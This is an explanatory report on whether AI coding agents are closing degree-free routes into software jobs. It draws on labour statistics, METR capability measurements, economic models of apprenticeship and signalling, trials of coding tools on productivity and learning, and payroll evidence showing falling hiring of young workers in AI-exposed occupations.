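# Coding automation, careers without a degree, and the political consequences

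## Who gets into programming without a degree

Programmers write, test and maintain the instructions that computers run. The median software developer in the United States earned $133,080 in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (2025). Unlike doctors and lawyers, programmers don't need a license. People have entered the field through computer science degrees, self-teaching, community college, short private courses (bootcamps) and related jobs in technical support. AI systems can now do a large part of the work, including much of what employers used to give beginners.

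A degree-free route into an occupation does not require a bachelor's degree, though it may include an apprenticeship, a certificate or a short course. People who take one are usually trying to reach the bottom of a career ladder, a sequence of jobs in which each one teaches and certifies the skills needed for the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes such a ladder in computing. Computer programmers, who write and test code, may with experience become software developers, who work out what users need and design the system, and some go on to management. People often use "programmer" and "developer" interchangeably, and many developers write their own code, but programmers earned a median of $98,670 in 2024, about $34,000 less than developers.

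### What a junior developer does

A junior job is a first professional post in an occupation, usually with well-specified tasks and supervision. In software, the work tends to arrive as tickets, which are short written requests, such as to correct the date format on an invoice or make a sign-up form reject an empty e-mail address. The junior developer reproduces the fault, finds the lines responsible, changes them, and adds an automated test, a small program that fails if the fault returns. In code review, a senior developer then reads the change line by line and usually asks for revisions. The fix may fail for customers in another time zone, for example, or a colleague may have already written a function for the same purpose. The junior revises and resubmits, and after some months of this the tickets get bigger, progressing to a new page or report and eventually a small feature from start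 to finish.

The employer gets some useful repairs from the arrangement. The junior gets two things, the more obvious of which is training. Anyone can learn the grammar of a programming language from a book because it is codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from text. Knowing which parts of a company's software are fragile, how much testing is enough, and when the request itself is a mistake is mostly tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside someone who already has it. Juniors learn a good deal of it through code review.

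Applicants also need to prove their ability. An employer cannot see directly how well an applicant programs, and so relies on signals, meaning evidence of ability that is visible before hiring. These include a degree, a portfolio of finished projects, and a vendor's certificate, which some companies require for the products they use. A past job in the field is probably the most convincing signal, since somebody has already paid the applicant to do the work and can vouch for the result. A junior job gives a graduate a second strong signal, but for a person without a degree it is often the first signal that the next employer will trust. The job therefore matters more to that person than its modest tasks would suggest.

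### How open the computing jobs have been

A Bureau of Labor Statistics table shows how much education workers aged 25 and over in each occupation have completed, based on Census Bureau survey data for 2022 and 2023. The share with less than a bachelor's degree is a rough measure of how open each job has been to people without one.

| Occupation | No bachelor's degree (%) | No college degree of any kind (%) |
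|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 14.0 | 10.1 |
| Software testers | 27.2 | 19.5 |
| Computer programmers | 28.7 | 19.8 |
| Web developers | 29.9 | 20.7 |
| Network architects | 45.6 | 30.3 |
| Network administrators | 47.0 | 31.1 |
| User support specialists | 50.5 | 35.8 |
| All occupations | 58.0 | 48.5 |

(The gap between the two columns is people with an associate's degree, which usually takes two years. The Bureau uses one set of figures for user support and network support, so that row is approximate.)

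Only a minority of software developers ever entered the occupation without a degree. About one in seven lacks a bachelor's degree, close to the share in electrical engineering (16%) and mechanical engineering (18%), neither of which is widely known as a career for the self-taught. The share without a degree was about twice as high in programming, web development and testing, though seven in ten workers in each still had one.

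In support and network jobs, by contrast, about half the workers have no bachelor's degree. Support pays a median of $61,550, less than half of what developers earn but well above the median for all workers. Network architects, who design an organization's data networks, had median pay of $130,390, almost the same as developers, yet 46% of them have no bachelor's degree. People commonly become network architects after years of running an employer's networks, so it looks like experience could substitute for a degree in moving up to this job.

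These numbers all describe everyone in the job, including people who started in the 1990s, not just those entering now. They leave out workers under 25, including those who went straight from high school into a first programming job. They also don't show how people entered the field. More than half of developers without a bachelor's degree have some college education but no degree, and an unknown number of them studied computing for a year or two before leaving.

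Data USA's *Software developers*, a profile based on 2024 census figures, counts 2,019,249 developers, of whom 1,065,270 had a bachelor's degree as their highest and 664,269 had a graduate degree. That leaves about 290,000 without a bachelor's degree, or 14%, the same share as in the Bureau's table. The Bureau counts fewer developers, about 1.7 million jobs, and at that total the number would be nearer 240,000.

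Learning to program outside a computer science department is different from getting in without a degree. In the same profile, only about 628,000 of the roughly 1.73 million developers with degrees had majored in computer and information sciences. Another 485,000 had studied engineering and 156,000 business. Many of those who majored in other subjects must have learned much of their programming on their own, on a course or at work, as someone without a degree would. The popular picture of the self-taught programmer is probably based in large part on these people, who already had degrees.

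Official career guidance makes a degree seem more necessary than the head count does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a bachelor's degree as the "typical entry-level education" for developers, programmers, testers, web developers and network architects. Its *Education and training data* (2026) explains that the Bureau's economists assign each occupation the path that most workers need to enter it and become competent, and leave out any other path. The label is a judgment about the usual way in, and workers may well have more or less schooling. The Bureau refers readers to its handbook for alternatives, but the handbook's section on becoming a developer covers only degrees. A high school student could therefore mistake the label for a rule, despite the 290,000 workers without a degree.

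### What AI can do now

Coding automation is the use of AI to write, test and change software. With the first widely used tools, such as GitHub Copilot, the programmer began a line and the tool suggested the rest of it, or the next few lines. The programmer still decided what to build, checked each suggestion and ran the result. Chat assistants later produced whole functions on request. The current tools are agents, which do the daily work of a junior developer, apart from the learning. An agent takes a written request, searches the existing software for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass, then hands the change to a person or another agent for review.

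The companies that build coding tools have gone furthest in using them. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's production software rose from single digits in February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, to more than 80% in May 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), citing the company's stock market filing, reports that the share was above 90% by September and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic did not define a contribution, and volume of code is a poor measure of work done, since a long program can be worse than a short one. The company is also an unusual employer, because it has its own model and staff who know it well. Still, typing out code there became mostly automated in about a year and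 a half.

The most useful measure of what agents can do in general comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. A year later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at around five hours and its successor, released ten weeks afterwards, at around 12 hours. In METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to a new set of much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's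 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The exact hours are uncertain. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate, and METR mostly estimated the human times in the new set instead of measuring them. But errors of that kind are far too small to explain a rise from one hour to about a working week in twenty months.

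The measure is relevant to beginners because of the kind of task it uses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. That is close to the kind of task a junior developer is assigned. The people METR timed had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so someone in a first job would presumably have needed longer.

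The models do worse on work without a checkable answer. Faisal describes a task in which METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use. The staff judged none of the designs good enough, though the best model was "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Companies give senior developers the job of choosing what is worth building and recognizing when a plausible design will cause trouble later.

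A stronger objection is that AI generally does better on test tasks than on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. In that data, AI succeeded four times out of five on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend would give figures 33 and 41 times as high, or roughly nine hours and six. The gap matters a great deal for forecasts about AI taking over research, which is Naam's target. It probably matters less for junior work, because the tasks in Naam's comparison are research tasks that depend on projects with a long history, while a good junior ticket has already been cut down to a size a newcomer can manage. Some junior tickets also depend on a project's history, and agents will do worse on those than METR's numbers would imply.

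### Three open questions

Employers have not necessarily stopped hiring junior developers just because AI can do their tasks. An occupation's AI exposure is an estimate of the share of its tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for, and exposure alone does not predict job loss. Companies may want more software if it becomes cheaper. In the version of the Bureau's projections that Data USA carries, the number of developers grows by 10.2% over ten years, compared with 3.48% for all jobs. But total employment could grow while entry-level jobs disappear. Economists call a technical change seniority-biased when it lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones, and evidence for that has to come from hiring and payroll records.

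Developers with degrees outnumber those without by about six to one, so most of the people who lose out when a company stops hiring juniors will be graduates. People without degrees could also lose out, because graduates who cannot get a developer's job can apply for the web, testing and support jobs that used to be more open, and they have a degree to show employers. AI might help people without degrees if it teaches them faster or lets them show finished work that they could not have built alone.

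In a country of more than 150 million workers, the 290,000 would have very little political effect on their own. But many more people have counted on the route for themselves or their children, and some of them may feel its closing as a status loss, a fall in their standing relative to others or to what they expected, even if their income never drops. They might then support AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions that control how AI is built and used, including safety rules for the most capable systems. They might instead prefer job-protection policy, such as hiring subsidies, automation taxes or limits on replacing workers, and care little about AI governance more broadly. Or they might blame something other than AI.

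## Models and trials: why automation could close or widen the way in

A company with a good coding agent no longer needs a junior developer to fix date formats. It may still want one, because the junior will be worth more in three years and might meanwhile produce more with the agent than the agent does alone. Economists' models of this choice reach opposite conclusions. Researchers have also run controlled trials on one part of it, the effect of AI tools on how much beginners produce and learn.

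### Who pays for the training

Much of what a junior developer learns is useful to any employer. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for such general training, since a rival can hire the worker away afterward. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics writes that employers usually solve this by designing entry-level jobs so that juniors bring in enough money while they learn to cover the firm's costs before they can leave. A law firm, for instance, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review.

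In an invented example, a junior developer costs a software firm $70,000 a year and writes routine code worth $50,000. Senior colleagues spend time worth $20,000 reviewing the code and answering questions. After allowing for the chance that the developer leaves, the firm also expects to gain $45,000 later, because a trained developer will produce more than the salary costs.

| | Before AI | AI writes the routine code | Junior works with AI |
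|---|---|---|---|
| Junior's output | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Cost of mentoring | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Expected later value | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 75 | 30 | 85 |
| Cost of employing the junior | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Does the firm hire? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the second column, the junior is as able as before and no harder to train, but the job no longer pays for the training because an agent writes the same code for almost nothing. The later value would have to be 85 to justify the hire, up from 40.

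The third column depends on how much of the agent's work is credited to the junior. Suppose a senior developer could get 45 of the 60 by giving the agent the same instructions. Then the junior adds only 15, the total is 40 and the firm doesn't hire. So a junior who produces a lot with AI can't count on being hired unless a good part of that output depends on the junior.

The junior could also offer to work for less. In the second column, the firm would break even at a cost of 30. Someone with savings or well-off parents might accept that for a year or two, but someone who needs a living wage could not. Student loans will pay for a degree, but it's much harder to borrow against a badly paid first job. The degree-free route has been valuable partly because people could earn a salary while they learned.

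Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, treat the arrangement as an apprenticeship. The apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so works in exchange for it. The master has a reason to stretch the training out, because an apprentice who has learned everything can leave. In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, Kim (2026) reports the view of Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, that AI changes this bargain in two ways. It raises the minimum skill an apprentice needs to be useful, since one who can do only what AI does has nothing to offer. It also lets a fully trained person do more than they could without it.

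Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter and firms may stop offering it.

A simplified version of the argument shows why the threshold is *e*. Suppose a trained worker produces X a year, training lasts T years, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. The apprentice works unpaid until training ends and then keeps all of their output. Apprentices will leave early if they can earn more that way than by staying, so by time t the master can have taught them only enough to produce X·e^(−r(T−t)) a year. The master keeps that output, and its total present value, T·X·e^(−rT), is largest when T = 1/r. The apprentice therefore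 starts at X/*e*, about 37% of a trained worker's output. The schedule doesn't change if AI alone can do less than that. If AI can do more, the apprentice has to start at a higher level, which leaves the master less to teach in return for work.

At a discount rate of 20%, training lasts five years without AI. If AI alone could produce 80% of a trained worker's output, training would last about 13 months and the master would collect a little under half as much. But if AI also doubled what a trained worker could produce, that worker's output would be 2.5 times that of AI alone. Training would then last about four and a half years, and the master would collect about twice as much as without AI. Training always pays if this ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), and it can still pay if the ratio is somewhat lower.

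For software, then, the important number is how much better an experienced developer with agents is than the agents alone. Agents can now finish a working week's task, so they do far more alone than they used to. Experienced developers with agents can probably do more too, but this is harder to measure because their contribution is largely judgment about what to build.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a whole economy that trains people this way. In the model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert needs a fixed amount of routine work done. Machines can do part of it, and the expert hires several novices for the rest. Novices learn by working alongside an expert and end up with that expert's skill, so they will accept low pay to work for the best experts. But pay can't fall below zero, so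 the best experts have more willing novices than places.

When machines take over more of the routine work, each expert hires fewer novices. Output rises immediately, partly because machines do the routine work better. It also rises because the novices whom the top experts no longer need go to less skilled experts, who can now also produce. Nobody is unemployed, but fewer novices learn from the best experts, so the next generation is less skilled than it would have been.

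Ide illustrates this with a case in which each expert employs 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 after it. Those values imply that output immediately jumps by 68%. It then grows by about 10% a generation instead of 30%, and after three generations it is slightly lower than it would have been without automation. The values are only illustrative, but the case shows that counting junior jobs could miss the damage, because the number of employed novices never changes.

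Unlike the novices in the model, real applicants differ from one another. If the firms that train people best cut their junior places, the graduates who would have filled them can take jobs at less prestigious employers, ahead of people without degrees. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are already joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. He also cites research on a Fortune 500 company, where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. A junior who gets little attention from senior colleagues probably learns less, even in a job with the same title.

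Ide allows for an opposing force, which he calls the scale effect. If machines need less supervision than novices, an expert can run more projects at once and may employ more novices in total. This happens only if machines are much more productive than novices and the remaining novices' work doesn't delay everything else. In software, code review may be the obstacle, because a senior developer who has to read everything that juniors and agents submit can't take on many more projects.

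Companies could start training juniors by having them check AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a career ladder of this kind for call centers. A worker would start by answering calls, then handle the cases AI can't, then judge the quality of AI's answers, and eventually design AI conversations and supervise operations. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this or will hire fewer juniors and hope to find senior people elsewhere. This kind of training is difficult in software because reviewing code takes tacit knowledge that juniors have not yet acquired.

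### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Automation can change who is able to do a job, as well as what a beginner is worth to a firm. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each worker can do any task up to some level of difficulty, and that a worker must do every task in a job that machines don't. The hardest task left to people therefore determines who can enter the job.

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost the filing and basic arithmetic and kept the difficult reconciliations. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and record-keeping and kept the counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Between 1980 and 2018, the typical hourly pay of accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, inventory clerks' pay fell from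 $14.30 to $12.43 and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise each task requires by how rare and specialized the words in its official description are, then compared the task lists from 1977 and 2018. Wages rose by about 18% where the required expertise rose by one standard deviation, and employment in those occupations fell relative to others. They attribute the fall to a shortage of qualified people, but acknowledge it is also plausible that each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

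In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the idea to programming. For senior engineers, AI takes over simple tasks such as writing boilerplate code and looking up syntax, and leaves the design work. But for juniors it takes over the expert task, since writing code that works was the main thing they could offer. Autor and Thompson predict lower entry-level pay and possibly more jobs, filled by people who "understand what they want to build but lack deep technical skills".

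If they are right, entry-level programming would come to resemble user support, which is more open to people without degrees but pays far less than software development. An entry-level programming job could still be a step up for someone in low-wage work.

The prediction depends on which tasks are left for people. Autor and Thompson were writing about code-generation tools such as GitHub Copilot. Agents have since taken over much more of the well-specified work, and they do worst at tasks without a checkable answer. If a company still wants its developers to judge designs and catch expensive mistakes, the hardest remaining task is as hard as before and the job is no easier to enter. People who know what they want to build may then build it while working as shop managers or nurses, without being hired as programmers.

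Automation's effect on access to jobs can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson point to Amazon's warehouses, where inventory software first made the work simpler and opened it to far more people. Amazon now plans to use robots for much of the remaining work, which may leave fewer jobs that are more technical and better paid.

Autor and Thompson agree with Garicano, Rayo and Ide that AI makes a junior's code worth less, but they expect pay to adjust so that more people can enter. Garicano, Rayo and Ide emphasize that pay can fall only so far and that mentoring still costs the same. Autor and Thompson accept that firms can't all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else. They expect institutions to provide that experience, as medical residencies, trade apprenticeships and flight simulators do in other fields. They add that some of these are unpaid and some charge the trainee.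 A year of unpaid simulated work might replace the junior job, but it would keep out many of the people kept out by the cost of a degree.

### What a portfolio is still worth

Even a firm that wants beginners has to identify the capable ones, and AI can make the usual evidence less reliable. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants without degrees, 400 are capable programmers. Before AI, 80% of the capable applicants can show a good portfolio, and so can 20% of the others, who perhaps followed a tutorial closely or had help. Good portfolios therefore come from 320 capable applicants and 120 others, so an employer who sees one can be 73% confident that the applicant is capable (320 out of 440).

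If everyone uses AI, 95% of the capable applicants have a good portfolio, but so do 85% of the others. The employer now sees 380 good portfolios from capable people and 510 from the rest, so their confidence that an applicant with a good portfolio is capable drops to 43%. If the employer thinks 60% of degree holders are capable, judging by the degree alone, a self-taught applicant with a good portfolio used to rank ahead of a graduate with no portfolio and now ranks behind.

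Graduates make portfolios too. On the same assumptions, the figure for a graduate with a good portfolio falls from 86% to 63%. The figure falls for both kinds of applicant, but the gap between them grows from 13 percentage points to 20, because the degree still carries information when the portfolio carries hardly any.

The numbers are invented, but *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) offers some support for the effect on signals. It studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The study used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before such models were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored than average improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to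 value tailoring, because it took effort and the freelancers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

After AI writing tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before AI to estimate a model of the market, and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information at all. In the simulation, freelancers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. These are simulated effects, not changes observed on the site.

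The study supports the first half of the portfolio example, in which a signal loses its value once anyone can produce it easily. It doesn't test the second half, in which employers turn to degrees. Freelancer.com is a market for small one-off jobs, and in the simulation freelancers who could no longer signal their ability competed harder on price. Apart from the proposal, the information freelancers could show, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. An employer filling a permanent post has more information about applicants, and a degree is the easiest part of it to check.

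Employers could replace the portfolio with a test that applicants take in person, without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete with no check on AI use, and matched them to the entrants of two contests that ban AI and supervise participants in person. The qualifying rounds seem to have admitted people who used AI to practice more and screened out those who used it instead of practicing, although both groups could produce the same work with AI's help. The contests are for unusually strong students, so the result is better evidence about tests in general than about hiring. Supervised tests also cost employers much more than reviewing portfolios, so a company with hundreds of applicants will test only some of them, and may well use degrees to choose which.

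### Do coding tools help beginners most?

One early trial was more hopeful. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), 95 programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, and about half, chosen at random, could use GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Less experienced programmers gained more, which Peng and colleagues took as a promising sign for people trying to move into software careers. But three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot, and a small task with a clear goal suits such a tool well.

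Field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company covered nearly 5,000 developers doing their ordinary jobs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) summarizes the result as a productivity gain of about 26%, again with larger gains for the less experienced. The trials counted submitted changes and software builds, a weak measure of output because a developer can split the same work into more pieces. Both this result and the Copilot one come from early code-completion tools, not agents.

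Trials outside software found similar results. Customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems, and weaker or newer workers generally gained most, as they did in trials on consulting and writing. A likely reason is that the assistant gives newcomers some of the knowledge of experienced colleagues. But in a trial with small business owners in Kenya, AI advice helped those who were already doing well and worsened the results of weaker ones. How long any such advantage lasts depends on AI's progress. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess, a human and a computer together could beat either one alone, until computers improved so much that the human no longer helped.

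METR tested experienced developers instead. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers on established open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve) chose 246 tasks from their own lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had.

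METR (2026) repeated the exercise from August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. The repeat included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference.

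METR considers the new data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI would likely have helped most with those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the figures indicate.

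The developers in METR's second trial had a median of ten years' experience, so neither trial shows what agents do for a beginner. The finding that beginners gain most comes mainly from studies of tools that have since been superseded. It may still hold for agents, but using an agent requires writing a clear request, noticing when the result is subtly wrong and knowing what to ask for next, and experience helps with each of these.

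### Do beginners still learn?

A beginner who produces more with AI may be learning less, which would reduce the later value that the firm's decision to hire depends on. Shen and Tamkin, in work for the AI company Anthropic, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and was told to work as fast as possible. Half could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, how to read code that uses it and how to find errors.

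The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an agent's work. The AI group finished a few minutes sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. One reason the time saving was so small was that some participants spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

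Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | Time (minutes) | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 | 39 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 22 | 35 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 31 | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 24 | 86 |
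| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 | 68 |
| Asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 | 65 |

AI users who kept thinking about the code scored about as well as people without AI, or better. But each group had only a handful of members, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked how the code worked may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The participants are the study's main limitation for this report's question. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only two in each group had three years or less. They were professionals who spent an hour learning one new tool and took a quiz straight afterwards. A first-year developer has far more to learn, more time to learn it, and usually a colleague who reviews the result.

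Trials with students do include real beginners, and their results differ widely. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews them. In one, with about a thousand high school mathematics students, access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%, compared with students who never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam scores. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant improved later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations. People who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

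Fan interprets the result as depending on whether the learner or the AI does the thinking. The trials are consistent with this, but they randomized which kind of tool people got, not how they used it, so the explanation is likely but not proven. Fan also stresses that no study yet shows how AI is affecting learning across the whole population.

People without degrees could gain or lose the most from coding automation. AI tools can now explain any line of code to someone learning at home, as often as they ask and for little or no money. Such explanations used to be a large part of what a course provided. But nobody makes learners ask for them, and someone who needs a portfolio quickly has a strong reason to ask for the finished program instead. A first job brings similar pressure, since an employer who bought coding agents for speed may not welcome a junior developer who insists on writing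 code by hand.

### From a better beginner to a hired one

Even if the early trials were right that AI helps beginners most, companies might still hire fewer of them. If a company needs 100 small changes a month and a beginner makes ten, it employs ten beginners. If AI raises each beginner's output by 26%, eight can do the work. The company will employ ten again only if it wants 126 changes a month, and more than ten only if cheaper software makes it want more than that.

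The tool's effect on everyone else also matters. A trial compares a beginner who has AI with a beginner who doesn't, but the company compares a beginner who has AI with a senior developer who has it too, or with an agent working alone. In the earlier example, the senior's time spent on mentoring was worth 20. If the senior can now get the same routine code from an agent with attention worth less than 20, the beginner's improvement makes little difference to the decision.

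*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) includes a similar warning about its own index, which rates tasks by how easily AI could learn to do them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Employment in an occupation will depend on what share of its tasks AI can take over, whether the wages saved cover the cost of training the AI, and how much demand for the remaining work grows as output gets cheaper. A trial that times programmers on a set task doesn't measure any of these.

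Ide's scale effect is the most hopeful possibility, because senior developers would run more projects and need more juniors overall. He thinks the first employment records fit displacement better, since junior jobs shrank at firms that adopted generative AI while senior jobs held steady.

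## Payroll and employment records on young workers

ADP runs payroll for American employers with more than 26 million workers in total. Its records show each employee's age, job and whether they are still there a month later, so researchers can quickly see whether young people are getting into occupations whose work AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), uses these records to track employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A revision in August 2026 extended the study to June 2026, and much of the dispute about AI and entry-level jobs is over its results.

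### The 19% gap

The main sample is a balanced panel of firms present in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Without this restriction, a firm joining or leaving ADP would look like a burst of hiring or layoffs. The panel covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, depending on the month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups (quintiles) by AI exposure, which is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that GPT-4 could help a person finish in half the time. The most exposed quintile includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives, receptionists and chief executives. The least exposed quintile includes cleaners, plumbers and construction laborers.

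Employment in the whole panel rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and in the most exposed quintile it rose about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed quintiles is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

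This calculation uses the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened anyway, but some of their growth may have the same cause as the decline elsewhere. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 in the rest. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47. A young person who can't get a programming job and takes one in a warehouse makes the exposed group smaller and the other group larger, so the comparison counts that person twice. If such moves caused all of the divergence, both groups would otherwise have shrunk by 2%, like the age group as a whole, and employment in the exposed occupations would be about 9% lower than it would have been. If they caused less of it, the shortfall would be between 9% and 19%.

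By the study's measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still growing, but not faster than before. It widened by 15 points in the 32 months after ChatGPT's release and by four points in the next 11, even though coding agents improved greatly during that time. Employers may be slow to reorganize around new tools, or they may have cut hiring early because of what they expected AI to do.

### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

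The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022 both hiring rates and separation rates (the share of workers who leave a firm in a year) have fallen across the panel. Separation rates for young workers fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed, whereas layoffs would have pushed them up. The people who lost out are therefore mostly those whom no firm in the panel hired. They don't appear in layoff counts, and a self-taught programmer who applies for a year and gives up never appears in payroll records either.

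Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Anthropic classes a conversation as automating if the user hands over the task, and as complementary if the user is learning, checking work or refining a draft with Claude. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use in their occupation. This difference shrank with age and was close to zero for workers in their forties. Complementary use had no clear relation to young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

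The paper presents this as its most direct evidence on how AI might be responsible, because higher interest rates would not obviously affect occupations differently depending on how people use a chatbot. Offshoring might also explain the pattern, since tasks people can hand to a chatbot in one go may be easy to hand to a contractor abroad. Evidence against this explanation is that young workers in exposed jobs did worse even in occupations that people cannot do remotely.

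Pay changed much less than employment. In Autor and Thompson's theory, pay may fall and more people may enter an occupation if AI takes over its expert tasks, while pay may rise and fewer people may enter if AI takes over its simple ones. So far, base pay has changed similarly across age groups and exposure levels, though for a time the pay of 22- to 25-year-old software developers grew somewhat faster than that of their older colleagues. This could be because firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average even if nobody got a raise. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of what some developers earn. Still, this evidence suggests that employers have cut the number of jobs without lowering pay or making the jobs easier to enter.

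### What the study shows about people without degrees

The study measures the share of graduates in each occupation, not the schooling of each worker. In its main estimate, which covers firms present since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimate to about 9 points, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. In the larger sample of firms present since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the estimate from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

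Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two interpretations. Something other than AI, such as pandemic damage to students' education, may have hurt graduate occupations, in which case the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Or AI itself may have hurt these occupations more, because it is best at the codified knowledge that formal schooling teaches. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

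The data cannot settle this for software development. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has a graduate share above 35%, so there is no comparison group of graduate-heavy jobs with little exposure to AI. About 86% of software developers have degrees. In occupations where more than 70% of workers do, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs.

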